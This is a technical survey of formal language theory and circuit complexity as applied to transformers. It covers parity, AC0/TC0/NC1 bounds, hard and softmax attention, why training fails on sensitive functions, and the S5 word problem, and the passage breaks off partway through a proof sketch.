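# Formal languages, automata and circuits as measures of what language models can compute

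## Formal languages, the machines that recognise them, and the language model as one such machine

Formal language theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies sets of strings and the machines that can tell which strings belong to a given set. Neural networks have been part of the field from the start. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of artificial neurons that behaved much like a finite automaton, the simplest machine in the theory, and in 1956 Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky developed the idea. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) traces this history. Since about 2019 researchers have applied the theory to neural networks again, above all to the transformer, the design behind essentially all large language models. They prove theorems about which sets of strings a transformer can recognise or write, on inputs of any length.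 Such a theorem can establish, before anyone trains a model, whether any transformer of a given type could check that brackets balance or follow a long series of swaps.

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and a formal language (or just a language) is any set of strings, usually an infinite one. Examples include the set of binary strings with an even number of 1s, the set of well-formed documents in JSON (a common text format for data), and the set of proofs that a proof-checking program accepts.

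A recogniser is a machine that takes a string and either accepts or rejects it. It recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string. For example, a machine that accepts every string does not recognise the language of strings with an even number of 1s, because it also accepts strings with an odd number. A generator is a machine that writes strings, and it generates a language if it can write every string in the language and no others.

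Comparing the classes below is informative only if strings can be arbitrarily long. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, point out that a maximum length makes every language finite, so many of the classes collapse into one, because a large enough lookup table can recognise any finite language. Real models do have a maximum length, in the hundreds of thousands of tokens, but it keeps growing.

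### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the classical way to sort formal languages, which has four levels, each with its own kind of machine.

The finite automaton is at the bottom of the hierarchy. It has a fixed number of states and reads the string once from left to right. Only the current state and the symbol being read determine the next state. The automaton accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Two states are enough for the language `ab*`, meaning one `a` followed by any number of `b`s. The `a` moves the machine from the start state to the accepting state, each `b` leaves it there, and any other symbol ends the run in rejection.

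The same machine cannot recognise aⁿbⁿ, the strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's. If it has k states, then two of the k + 1 inputs containing zero to k a's must leave it in the same state. Adding the right number of b's for one of them to both inputs gives one string in the language and one outside it, but the machine must accept both or reject both.

An automaton with a stack can recognise aⁿbⁿ by adding each a to the stack, removing one for each b, and accepting if the stack is empty at the end. It can't recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, because matching the b's against the a's empties the stack and leaves nothing to check the c's against. A linear-bounded machine can. It moves back and forth over the input and may overwrite it, with working space proportional to the input's length, so it can cross off one a, one b and one c on each pass until nothing remains. The most powerful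 machine in this hierarchy is the Turing machine, whose tape has no limit. It can recognise the set of all programs that eventually halt, by running the program and accepting if it stops. This is a weaker sense of "recognise", because the machine neither accepts nor rejects a program that runs forever.

| Level | Languages | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 3 | regular | finite automaton | `ab*` |
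| Type 2 | context-free | stack automaton | aⁿbⁿ |
| Type 1 | context-sensitive | linear-bounded machine | aⁿbⁿcⁿ |
| Type 0 | recursively enumerable | Turing machine | programs that halt |

Stack automata must be allowed to be nondeterministic to recognise all context-free languages. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves at a given step, and it accepts an input if any sequence of moves succeeds. Finite automata recognise the same class of languages with or without nondeterminism.

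How hard a language is to recognise also depends on what kind of memory the machine has, so the hierarchy is not the only sensible way to order languages. Merrill notes that a machine with two counters and no stack easily recognises aⁿbⁿcⁿ, by counting a's against b's and b's against c's, but cannot recognise balanced brackets of two kinds, a context-free language that a machine with a stack recognises easily.

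### A second scale, made of circuits

A finite automaton takes one step per symbol, and each step depends on the one before. A transformer with forty layers does forty rounds of work however long the input is, and handles all positions in parallel within each round. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give this difference as the main reason why the Chomsky hierarchy fits transformers badly. The hierarchy suits recurrent networks, the older design that updates a state symbol by symbol. A Boolean circuit is the natural comparison for a fixed number of parallel rounds.

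A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits on its incoming wires, starting from the input bits, and the last gate outputs accept or reject. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of parallel steps needed if every gate fires as soon as it can. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Theorists usually add a uniformity condition, which requires that a computation with very limited resources can describe the circuit for length n. Strobl and colleagues show that without this condition tiny circuits can recognise undecidable languages, because the designer can build the answer for each length into the circuit for that length.

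Three circuit classes and two ordinary ones matter here. In all three circuit classes the size may grow only polynomially with n.

| Class | Definition | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | does every a come before every b? |
| TC0 | AC0 with majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | are there more 1s than 0s? |
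| NC1 | depth proportional to log n; gates with at most two inputs | is this Boolean formula, with its values filled in, true? |
| L (logarithmic space) | a Turing machine with about log n cells of working memory beside its read-only input | does a path join these two points of an undirected graph? |
| P | a Turing machine that runs in polynomial time | can this context-free grammar produce this string? |

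A circuit of logarithmic depth can solve the even-number-of-1s problem, known as parity. It combines neighbouring bits in pairs, writing 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Each combination needs a few gates, and each round halves the number of bits. The circuit repeats this until one bit remains, which takes twenty rounds for a million bits. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that this balanced tree gives the right answer for every input length.

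This scale ranks languages differently from Chomsky's. No stack automaton can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, yet the language is in AC0, the weakest class in the table. The circuit for length 300 only has to check that the first hundred symbols are a's, the next hundred b's and the rest c's, which is one big AND over simple tests. Parity needs only a two-state automaton but lies outside AC0, and some regular languages are as hard as anything in NC1, such as the one for tracking five objects through a series of swaps. A finite automaton can recognise these regular languages with almost no memory because it takes one step per symbol, whereas a constant-depth circuit has the same number of steps however long the input is.

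The known order is

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

and the leftmost sign is the only one in the row that anyone has proved strict. Majority lies in TC0 and provably not in AC0. In fact it is the standard complete problem for TC0, as *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) notes in its definitions, meaning that every other problem in the class reduces to it. The examples in the table for NC1, L and P are complete for their classes in the same way, so each lies outside the class above it exactly if the inclusion is strict. Whether it is, nobody knows. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a July 2025 seminar, mark the step from TC0 to NC1 as open. Kolaitis and Sengupta, in August 2026, still list even TC0 = P as a possibility that no one has excluded.

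The AI-generated proofs of autumn 2026 settled related questions but did not separate TC0 from NC1, or L from P. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow algorithms for satisfiability must be. P versus NP itself was still open when he wrote on 24 November. VP and VNP concern arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. The new lower bound for matrix multiplication also concerns arithmetic circuits and, according to the complexity theory blog Computational Complexity (2026), comes with no bound for Boolean circuits.

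When a paper concludes that transformers cannot solve some NC1-complete problem, the conclusion usually carries the condition "unless TC0 = NC1". Most specialists expect the two classes to differ, but a respectable hardness assumption was recently disproved, so the condition belongs in any statement of the result.

### What a transformer computes in one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes n tokens as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A token is the model's unit of text, often a piece of a word. In formal language theory, it is a symbol of the alphabet.

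The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. It looks up a vector for the token and adds another that depends on the token's position, because attention on its own ignores order. Each later layer updates all n vectors.

A layer has two parts. In the attention part, every position collects information from other positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position i by three matrices of trained weights and so obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the length m of the key vector:

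sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m

The softmax function turns these scores into weights,

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

which are positive and sum to 1. Position i then receives the weighted average αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ, passes it through one more matrix and adds the result to its own vector. Several such averages, called heads, run side by side with different matrices.

The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by a second matrix, adding constants after each multiplication. It then again adds the result to the position's vector.

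A network can use this average to solve majority in a single layer, which no AC0 circuit family can do. If every score is equal, every weight is 1/n. If the value is also 1 at each 1 in the string and 0 at each 0, the average is the fraction of 1s, which is 0.6 for 10110. A feed-forward step can then compare that fraction with 0.5.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and applies another softmax, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

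This network can be treated as a machine in the sense of formal language theory in two ways, as a recogniser or as a generator. To make it a recogniser, one replaces its last step with one that outputs a single probability, and the network accepts a string if that probability is at least 1/2. A generator needs a rule for which strings belong to its language, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Strobl and colleagues report one definition that fixes a threshold ε and includes a string if each of its tokens has probability at least ε given the tokens before it. A sampler that discards every token with probability below ε then generates only strings in that language. The same network can generate different languages at different thresholds.

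### What a theorem has to fix

"Transformer" covers many machines, and a theorem holds for the one its author wrote down. At least these choices have to be settled:

- The kind of attention. Softmax spreads weight over all positions. Hard attention puts it all on the highest score; if several positions tie, "unique" hard attention picks one of them and "average" hard attention shares the weight equally. Unique hard attention cannot take averages, and transformers that use it recognise only languages in AC0.
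- Precision. With eight bits after the binary point the smallest positive number is 1/256, so an even average over 1,000 positions, with weights of 1/1,000, rounds to nothing. Many authors therefore let the number of bits grow with log n, which puts softmax transformers in TC0; with a fixed number of bits they drop to AC0. Even the moment of rounding, after each addition or once at the end of a sum, can affect the result.
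- Masking. In a language model each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Encoders, the variant for classifying whole texts, have no such mask. With unique hard attention, a mask that also excludes the position itself gives more power than one that includes it.
- Position information. Masked transformers with unique hard attention and no position vectors at all recognise exactly the star-free languages, the regular languages whose automata never have to count modulo a number. Periodic position vectors add tests such as "this position is even".
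- The number of layers. Most theorems hold it constant while n grows. Barcelo and colleagues mention a construction in which about log n layers suffice to simulate any finite automaton.
- Intermediate tokens. A model that may write and reread its own working before it answers is a much stronger machine. With polynomially many such tokens it can reach all of P.

Kolaitis and Sengupta add that layer normalisation, a rescaling step their definition omits, can drastically change the architecture's power. This step settles the best-known disagreement in the field.

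Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a softmax transformer cannot handle parity, but in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built one that does. The survey by Strobl and colleagues explains why both proofs are correct.

Hahn's argument relies on attention being a weighted average over positions. If attention scores stay bounded, each of the n positions gets a weight of roughly 1/n. If the rest of the network also cannot magnify small differences without limit (Lipschitz continuity), changing one symbol moves the final output by at most c/n for some constant c. But changing one symbol always flips the parity, so a model that recognises parity must give strings that differ in one symbol outputs on opposite sides of 1/2. Both outputs must therefore lie within c/n of 1/2. With c = 10 and n = 10,000, every output lies between 0.499 and 0.501. Hahn required the model's probabilities to approach the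 true ones as strings get longer, which this bound makes impossible.

Chiang and Cholak gave two constructions, each of which drops one of Hahn's conditions. The first keeps the network smooth and requires only that the output fall on the correct side of 1/2. It is right on every string, but its output approaches 1/2 as strings get longer. The second restores the confidence with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, layer normalisation turns the vector (δ, −δ) into (1, −1) for any δ > 0, so a gap of size 1/n returns to full size. With ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.0001, the first entry is about 0.03, and it shrinks further as δ does.

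Every implementation that Strobl and colleagues know of sets ε above zero, so on this point Hahn's assumptions are closer to the networks people run. The high-confidence construction is better read as a proof that the impossibility result depends on ε. The claims "transformers can recognise parity" and "transformers cannot" are both incomplete without the assumptions behind them.

### Representing, learning and performing

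All of this concerns what an architecture can represent, meaning whether some setting of the weights performs the task. Whether training finds such a setting and how a deployed model responds to a given string are two further questions.

If no weights allow a model to recognise a language at all lengths, no training procedure will find them. If such weights do exist, training may still not find them. Strobl and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Suitable weights certainly exist for that task, because strings of at most 50 symbols make a finite problem. The failure was therefore one of learning, even if the theory of unbounded strings gave reason to expect it.

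Gail Weiss presented a cleaner case, with two toy languages, in the seminar report by Barcelo and colleagues. In "copy" a string is followed by itself, as in abcabc. In "pairs" every symbol comes twice, as in aabbcc. A transformer with four layers and four heads learned either language quickly. When Weiss trained it on a mixture, with a first token identifying the language, it still learned pairs early, but copy took about eight times as long. Some initial training on copy alone removed most of the delay.

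The participants found both languages very easy to express in a transformer, so capacity was not the obstacle. They even sketched a two-layer solution for a harder combination, strings of pairs followed by their own copy. Once the network had learned pairs, its error on them stayed near zero for the rest of training, possibly because the search could no longer leave the region of weights where pairs worked. The group had tested none of its several hypotheses and had not yet ruled out badly chosen training settings.

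A deployed model differs in further ways from the model a theorem describes. Its tokeniser splits the input into chunks that need not match the symbols of the formal language. Its context window is finite. Most current models write intermediate tokens, so a limit on a single forward pass applies to each token, not to the whole answer. The network's probabilities are a fixed function of the input, but the program that picks the tokens usually samples at random. If a model puts 99.9% of its probability on valid continuations at every step, and the sampler does not exclude unlikely tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens is valid about 37% of the time.

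## Deciding whether a string holds an even number of 1s

An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", solves parity. It starts in "even", which is also the accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. On the input 1011, which has three 1s, the automaton goes to "odd", stays there, returns to "even" and ends in "odd", so it rejects the string. Evaluating a chain of negations is the same problem, as Hahn (2019) points out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. For example, "not not not true" is false because it has three nots, an odd number.

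### Why a fixed number of parallel steps is not enough

Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that parity lies outside AC0. The simplest case is a circuit with a single OR gate over a layer of AND gates. Each AND gate has to test all n bits, because a gate that left one out would output 1 on some even string and also on the odd string that differs only in that bit. A gate that tests every bit outputs 1 on exactly one string, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n-bit strings are even, so for 20 bits the circuit needs 524,288 AND gates.

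Deeper circuits need fewer gates, and the proof for them works by fixing most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs then almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes constant, while a gate with few inputs keeps very few free bits. Rewriting an AND of small ORs as an OR of small ANDs then lets two neighbouring layers of gates merge. After a constant number of rounds, a circuit of polynomial size no longer depends on all the bits that are still free. Parity depends on every one of them, so the circuit cannot compute it.

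Parity does not need many gates, so the obstacle is depth. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) sorts the regular languages by the size of their smallest circuits when depth is unrestricted: constant, close to log n, or proportional to n. Parity belongs to the last group, and every regular language has circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth.

A hard-attention transformer also has a fixed number of layers, but its vectors hold real numbers, and the circuit proofs did not seem to apply. Hahn found another way to fix inputs. Suppose a network has one head, which scores every 1 above every 0 and picks the leftmost position in a tie. If the first symbol is a 1, the head reads position 1 whatever the rest of the string contains.

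The general proof ranks the positions for each head by the highest score that any input could give them. It then fixes a few symbols so that some high-ranking positions reach their top score. The head can no longer choose positions further down the ranking, so each head in the first layer chooses among a bounded number of positions. The first layer's output at each position then depends on only a few symbols, and the proof continues with the second layer. After the last layer, 99% of the symbols (or any other fraction below 100%) can still be free, and the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. A long enough string therefore has a free symbol that does not affect the output, although flipping it changes the parity.

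The proof fails for the language of strings without any 0, because fixing a single symbol to 0 determines the answer. It should fail there, since one attention head can recognise the language by searching for a 0. Hahn's paper, published in a journal in 2020, also contains the argument about softmax attention and fading confidence described earlier.

### Turning the transformer into a circuit

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved more generally that every language that a transformer with unique hard attention recognises is in AC0. They did this by building a circuit for the transformer layer by layer.

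The proof first bounds the information at each position. The real numbers the network computes at a position are a function of the information that has reached that position, so a record of that information can replace each vector. The initial record holds the symbol, its position and the length n. Each layer then adds one fetched record per head. For a binary string of length 1,000, counting an end marker, the initial record takes 22 bits. With one head, the record takes 44 bits after the first layer and 88 after the second. In general, its length is a constant times log n. Any function of c log n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a lookup circuit of depth three and polynomial size can compute it.

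For each position and each head, the circuit then works as follows:

1. A lookup circuit for every other position j computes j's score, as a rank among all possible scores (depth 3).
2. Further lookup circuits compare the scores two at a time (depth 3).
3. An AND gate for each j tests whether j does at least as well as every other position, and two more levels of gates pick the leftmost winner (depth 3).
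4. A level of AND gates and a level of OR gates copy the winner's record (depth 2).

Each transformer layer requires eleven levels of gates, whatever the length of the string. The construction fails if attention takes averages, because an average over an arbitrary subset of positions can have exponentially many values, which do not fit into a record of that length. Transformers with average hard attention can recognise majority, which is outside AC0.

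### The exact classes

AC0 is only an upper limit. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives the exact class, the star-free languages, for masked hard attention without position information. The proof uses translations between networks and linear temporal logic, which describes a string by what holds at each position and at the positions before and after it. For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on are exactly those in which the last symbol is b, every b has an a just before it, and every a except the first has a b just before it. A head can check the symbol just before a position by reading the nearest position that the mask allows.

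This depends on a mask that stops each position from attending to itself. With the usual mask, which allows it, a hard-attention network cannot distinguish ab from aab, so it cannot recognise this language.

No formula of this logic describes the set of even-length strings of a's. Periodic position vectors solve that problem by marking the even positions. Yang and colleagues show that sine and cosine position vectors of rational frequency expand the class to all regular languages in AC0, which still excludes parity.

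Softmax attention with a fixed number of bits is weaker still. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that, with a strict mask and no position vectors, these transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in a fragment of temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position". These are the languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. The parity automaton returns to its starting state at every second 1, so these transformers cannot recognise parity. They also cannot recognise the language of strings that end in 1, because its automaton moves back and forth between two states as 1s and 0s alternate.

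The class of languages a network can recognize depends on when it rounds. Li and Cotterell assume that it rounds during the calculation, so the number of nonzero attention weights is bounded. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, assume that the network computes averages exactly and rounds them afterwards, and their upper bound allows comparisons of counts. Such a network can average +1 for each 1 and −1 for each 0, then round down. The result is negative exactly when the 0s outnumber the 1s, whatever the string's length.

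Li and Cotterell also trained the transformer from their theorem and an LSTM, a common recurrent network, on twelve languages. The training strings had up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had 41 to 500. They did fifteen runs per language, using five random seeds with each of three learning rates. The table gives the percentage of test strings that the networks classified correctly.

| Language | In the predicted class? | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean | LSTM, mean |
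|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNT (needs a counter) | no | 83.3 | 53.6 | 86.9 |
| PARITY | no | 52.1 | 50.6 | 100.0 |
| DYCK-(1,2) (brackets at most two deep) | no | 83.4 | 64.2 | 99.3 |
| DYCK-(1,1) (brackets at most one deep) | no | 87.7 | 71.5 | 88.8 |
| LT-2 (which neighbouring pairs occur) | no | 62.1 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| RDP-1 (right-deterministic) | no | 90.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| LAST (tests the last symbol) | no | 64.8 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
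| PT-2 (which symbols precede which) | yes | 100.0 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| LT-1 (which symbols occur) | yes | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 |
| LDP-2 (left-deterministic) | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LDP-1 (left-deterministic) | yes | 100.0 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| FIRST (tests the first symbol) | yes | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The LSTM's best run reached 100% on every language, so the training data were sufficient. The transformer reached 100% on exactly the five languages in the predicted class, and on parity it did no better than guessing.

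The theorem does not fully explain these results. Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers and strings short enough for attention to spread evenly over all earlier positions without any weight rounding to zero. The proof depends on such rounding, but the networks failed without it. At these lengths, the failures are better evidence of what training finds than of what the weights could represent. The networks also lacked the position information that most deployed models have.

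### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down the weights of a softmax transformer that recognises parity at every input length. It has two layers, two heads per layer and vectors of nine numbers. The input begins with a start marker at position 0, and n is the length of the input including that marker. The position vector for position i contains i/n and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

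On 1011 the network has five positions, numbered 0 to 4. In the first layer a head with equal weights computes the fraction of 1s, k/n = 3/5, and also 1/n = 1/5. The feed-forward part at position i then computes

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n,

which is 1/n if i = k and 0 everywhere else. This marks position 3, because the string has three 1s. In the second layer one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more to even ones. Both average the marks, and the network subtracts one average from the other. The result is positive if the marked position is odd, as it is here. Chiang and Cholak accept the odd strings. Reversing the sign gives a network that accepts the even ones.

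The network made no mistakes in tests on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but its margin is tiny. For even n, the final number is ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant the designer picks. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the output probability for an odd string is about 0.5000004. Layer normalisation can restore the confidence if ε meets the condition described earlier.

This is consistent with the exact results above because the construction uses position vectors that depend on n and numbers whose precision grows with n. A later paper, *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025), gives a construction that needs a third layer but computes its 1/(2n) term inside the network.

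Suitable weights therefore exist. But when Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on parity, the networks did not learn it.

### Why training misses the solution

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the failure to the fact that flipping any input bit changes the answer. They measure this with average sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, the maximum, and 1 for "is the first bit a 1?". For majority it grows like √n, because a single flip matters only when the 0s and 1s nearly balance.

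Their main theorem connects this number to the weights. Take a network with outputs +1 and −1, and add a small random change of size ρ to its weights. For any ρ, however small, and long enough strings, the mean squared change in the output is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. (The theorem requires vectors more than twelve times as wide as the network is deep.) For parity the ratio is 1, which is exactly the error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. So a minute disturbance of the weights can cost the network everything it knew about long strings. For majority the ratio is about 1/√n, which tends to zero, and the theorem sets no such limit.

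The weights that solve parity thus sit at a minimum of the loss (the error that training reduces), and this minimum gets narrower as strings get longer. Hahn and Rofin found that training networks on longer inputs made the loss surface steeper around parity solutions, with no significant change for majority. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites similar work, in which the loss oscillates strongly very close to some key parameters.

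The narrowness of a minimum in the loss surface doesn't prove that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training) can never reach it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) still offers a rugged loss surface only as a possible reason why training fails. But this explanation fits the fact that transformers learn majority and functions of a few fixed bits well but fail on parity. Limits on what transformers can represent don't explain that difference, because suitable weights exist for all three.

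### Writing the running parity down

A model allowed to write intermediate tokens can avoid the problem. Given 1011, it writes the running parity after each symbol, using 1 for odd: 1, 1, 0, 1. The last token is the answer. Each token depends on only the previous running parity and the next input bit, so the sensitivity of each step is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin find that the sharpness disappears once the network has a scratchpad of this kind.

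There is some evidence that training can find this solution. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites experiments in which a chain of thought helped on parity, which transformers otherwise consistently struggle to learn on long inputs. Each step only computes the parity of two bits, and Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned parities of a few bits well. But the model must also find the right input bit at each step, and it can fail to do this on strings longer than those in training. The LSTM in Li and Cotterell's experiments, which can carry the running parity in its internal state, scored 100% on parity in every run.

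A model that writes down the parity after each bit can still get the final answer wrong. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of error, independently of the others, and the model continues from whatever it wrote. Two errors cancel, so the final answer is right when the number of errors is even. After n steps, the probability of this is (1 + 0.998ⁿ)/2, or about 57% for 1,000 bits.

### A real model is a finite machine

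A deployed model has a finite context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example), and its numbers have 16 or 32 bits. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs and internal states, which makes it a finite automaton. One can object that theorems about unbounded input length n are irrelevant to such a model.

For parity, the objection is partly right. The circuit that simulates a forty-layer hard-attention transformer is more than 400 gates deep. The tree of pairs described earlier needs only 18 rounds for 256,000 bits, and a forty-layer network with suitable position vectors has room for one round per layer. So the AC0 theorem leaves parity possible at the lengths people use. It rules out a single hard-attention network that works at every length, so the number of layers has to grow with the length of the string if the network is to stay a reasonable size. Training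 is a separate difficulty, which appears even on strings of a few dozen symbols.

Calling a model a finite automaton also leaves out the automaton's size. A recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each is an automaton with up to 2ᵏᴰ states, or 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ for 1,000 numbers of 16 bits. The two-state automaton at the start of this section and a lookup table with about 10¹⁵ rows are both finite and both give the parity of any 50-bit string, but the table has too many rows to fill from examples.

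*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares how large different machines must be to recognise the same language. The transformers it studies use masked hard attention, so they recognise only star-free languages, whereas recurrent networks recognise all regular languages. But for some star-free languages, the smallest recurrent network is exponentially larger than the transformer, and the smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger.

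The proof uses strings of numbered blocks, each containing a letter, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111. At every #, a head fetches the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. With n-bit numbers, a valid string has 2ⁿ blocks, but the network only compares n-bit numbers, so its size stays polynomial in n. Another head fetches the most recent earlier block with the same number. If the string consists of several rows of 2ⁿ blocks, that block is directly above the current one, so the network can check that each row follows from the previous row by a fixed rule.

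Bergsträßer and colleagues choose rules that make the rows record the steps of a machine that counts in binary with 2ⁿ bits, from all 0s to all 1s. Every accepted string then has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows. If an automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states, because a shortest accepting run never visits a state twice. So the automaton needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states, and a recurrent network needs at least 2ⁿ bits of memory, which is over a million bits for n = 20.

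For n = 5, the shortest accepted string has more than four billion symbols, so in practice it will never fit in a model's finite window. But the transformer's advantage over a recurrent network also appears at ordinary lengths. For example, a string might contain two rows of 1,024 numbered cells with one bit in each, about 25,000 symbols in all, and be accepted if the rows agree. A recurrent network has to keep all 1,024 bits of the first row in memory as it processes the second, while a transformer can look up each bit in the input by its cell number.

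Parity, by contrast, favours recurrent networks, which can decide it with one bit of memory, while no hard-attention transformer of any size can decide it at all lengths. Cotterell (2026), in *Two views of a language model*, concludes that the class of languages a model can recognise is the wrong measure by itself, because it ranks transformers below recurrent networks even though transformers routinely outperform them. The succinctness theorem covers hard attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave softmax attention with fixed precision to future work.

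Compact networks are also hard to check. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two deterministic finite automata recognise the same language. For two of these transformers, the same problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm needs memory exponential in the size of the networks. Deciding whether a single such transformer accepts at least one string is just as hard.

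## Tracking five objects through a series of swaps

With two objects, tracking swaps is the same problem as parity, because an even number of swaps restores the original order and an odd number reverses it. With five objects, the order in which the swaps happen also matters. If the row starts as ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping positions 2 and 5 gives BECDA. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives AECDB and then EACDB.

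Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton can track them with 120 states, one per order. A move can be any rearrangement, or permutation, of the five positions, and each permutation takes at most four swaps. The formal language is the set of all lists of moves that return every object to its starting place. Mathematicians call the task of recognising this language the word problem of S₅, the group of permutations of five objects.

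The problem is in NC1, because the tree that computes parity by combining pairs can also compose permutations, as long as it keeps them in order. Composing two permutations takes a lookup of constant size.

### Why five objects are enough and four are not

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the word problem of S₅ is complete for NC1, so every problem in the class reduces to it. He did this by turning a Boolean formula into a list of moves that leaves the objects in place if the formula is false and shifts them if it is true.

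Let A be the rotation that takes the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. Let B rotate positions 3, 4 and 5 in the same way, and let A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ undo them. To compute "x and y" for two input bits, take the list

A, B, A⁻¹, B⁻¹

and replace A and A⁻¹ by "do nothing" if x is 0, and B and B⁻¹ by "do nothing" if y is 0. If x is 0, only B and B⁻¹ can remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, A and A⁻¹ cancel. If both bits are 1, the object in position 2 ends in position 3, the one in 3 ends in 5 and the one in 5 ends in 2, while the other two return to where they were.

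The result is again a rotation of three objects, so once the positions are renamed, it can replace A or B in a larger "and". One more fixed rotation gives "not", and "or" can be built from "and" and "not". Each level of the formula quadruples the length of the list, so a formula of depth 10 becomes a list of about a million moves. Formulas of depth c log₂ n need about n²ᶜ moves, which is polynomial in n.

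The construction needs two rotations of three objects that overlap in exactly one position, which takes 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 positions. With only four positions, the two rotations overlap in at least two, and the list A, B, A⁻¹, B⁻¹ produces at most a double swap, such as 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Double swaps give the same result in either order, so at the next level everything cancels whatever the bits are. Other permutations of four objects can delay this collapse, but no later than the third level. With three objects, it happens by the second level. A group in which such nested combinations always collapse is called solvable, and S₅ is not solvable.

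A circuit can track three or four objects by counting, though the failure of Barrington's construction does not by itself make them easy to track. Each order of three objects amounts to zero, one or two steps of rotation, possibly followed by a flip. For each move, the circuit first finds whether the number of earlier flips is odd. It then adds up the rotation steps, subtracting those that come after an odd number of flips, and takes the total modulo 3. Tracking four objects takes four such counts, modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2, whose product is 24, the number of possible orders. Majority gates can count, so both problems are in TC0.

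Barrington's theorem applies to the word problem of every non-solvable group. One such group is A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses the theorem to show that following five tangled lines across a picture is NC1-complete.

### Building the circuit for a log-precision transformer

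William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers and numbers of c log n bits recognise only languages in TC0. The circuit for hard attention copies one record per head, which does not work for averages. Majority gates fill that gap. With fixed-point numbers, the circuit follows the network as follows:

1. **Input vectors.** Each depends on a token and a position, which take a constant times log n bits to write down. As with hard attention, a lookup circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute any function of so few bits.
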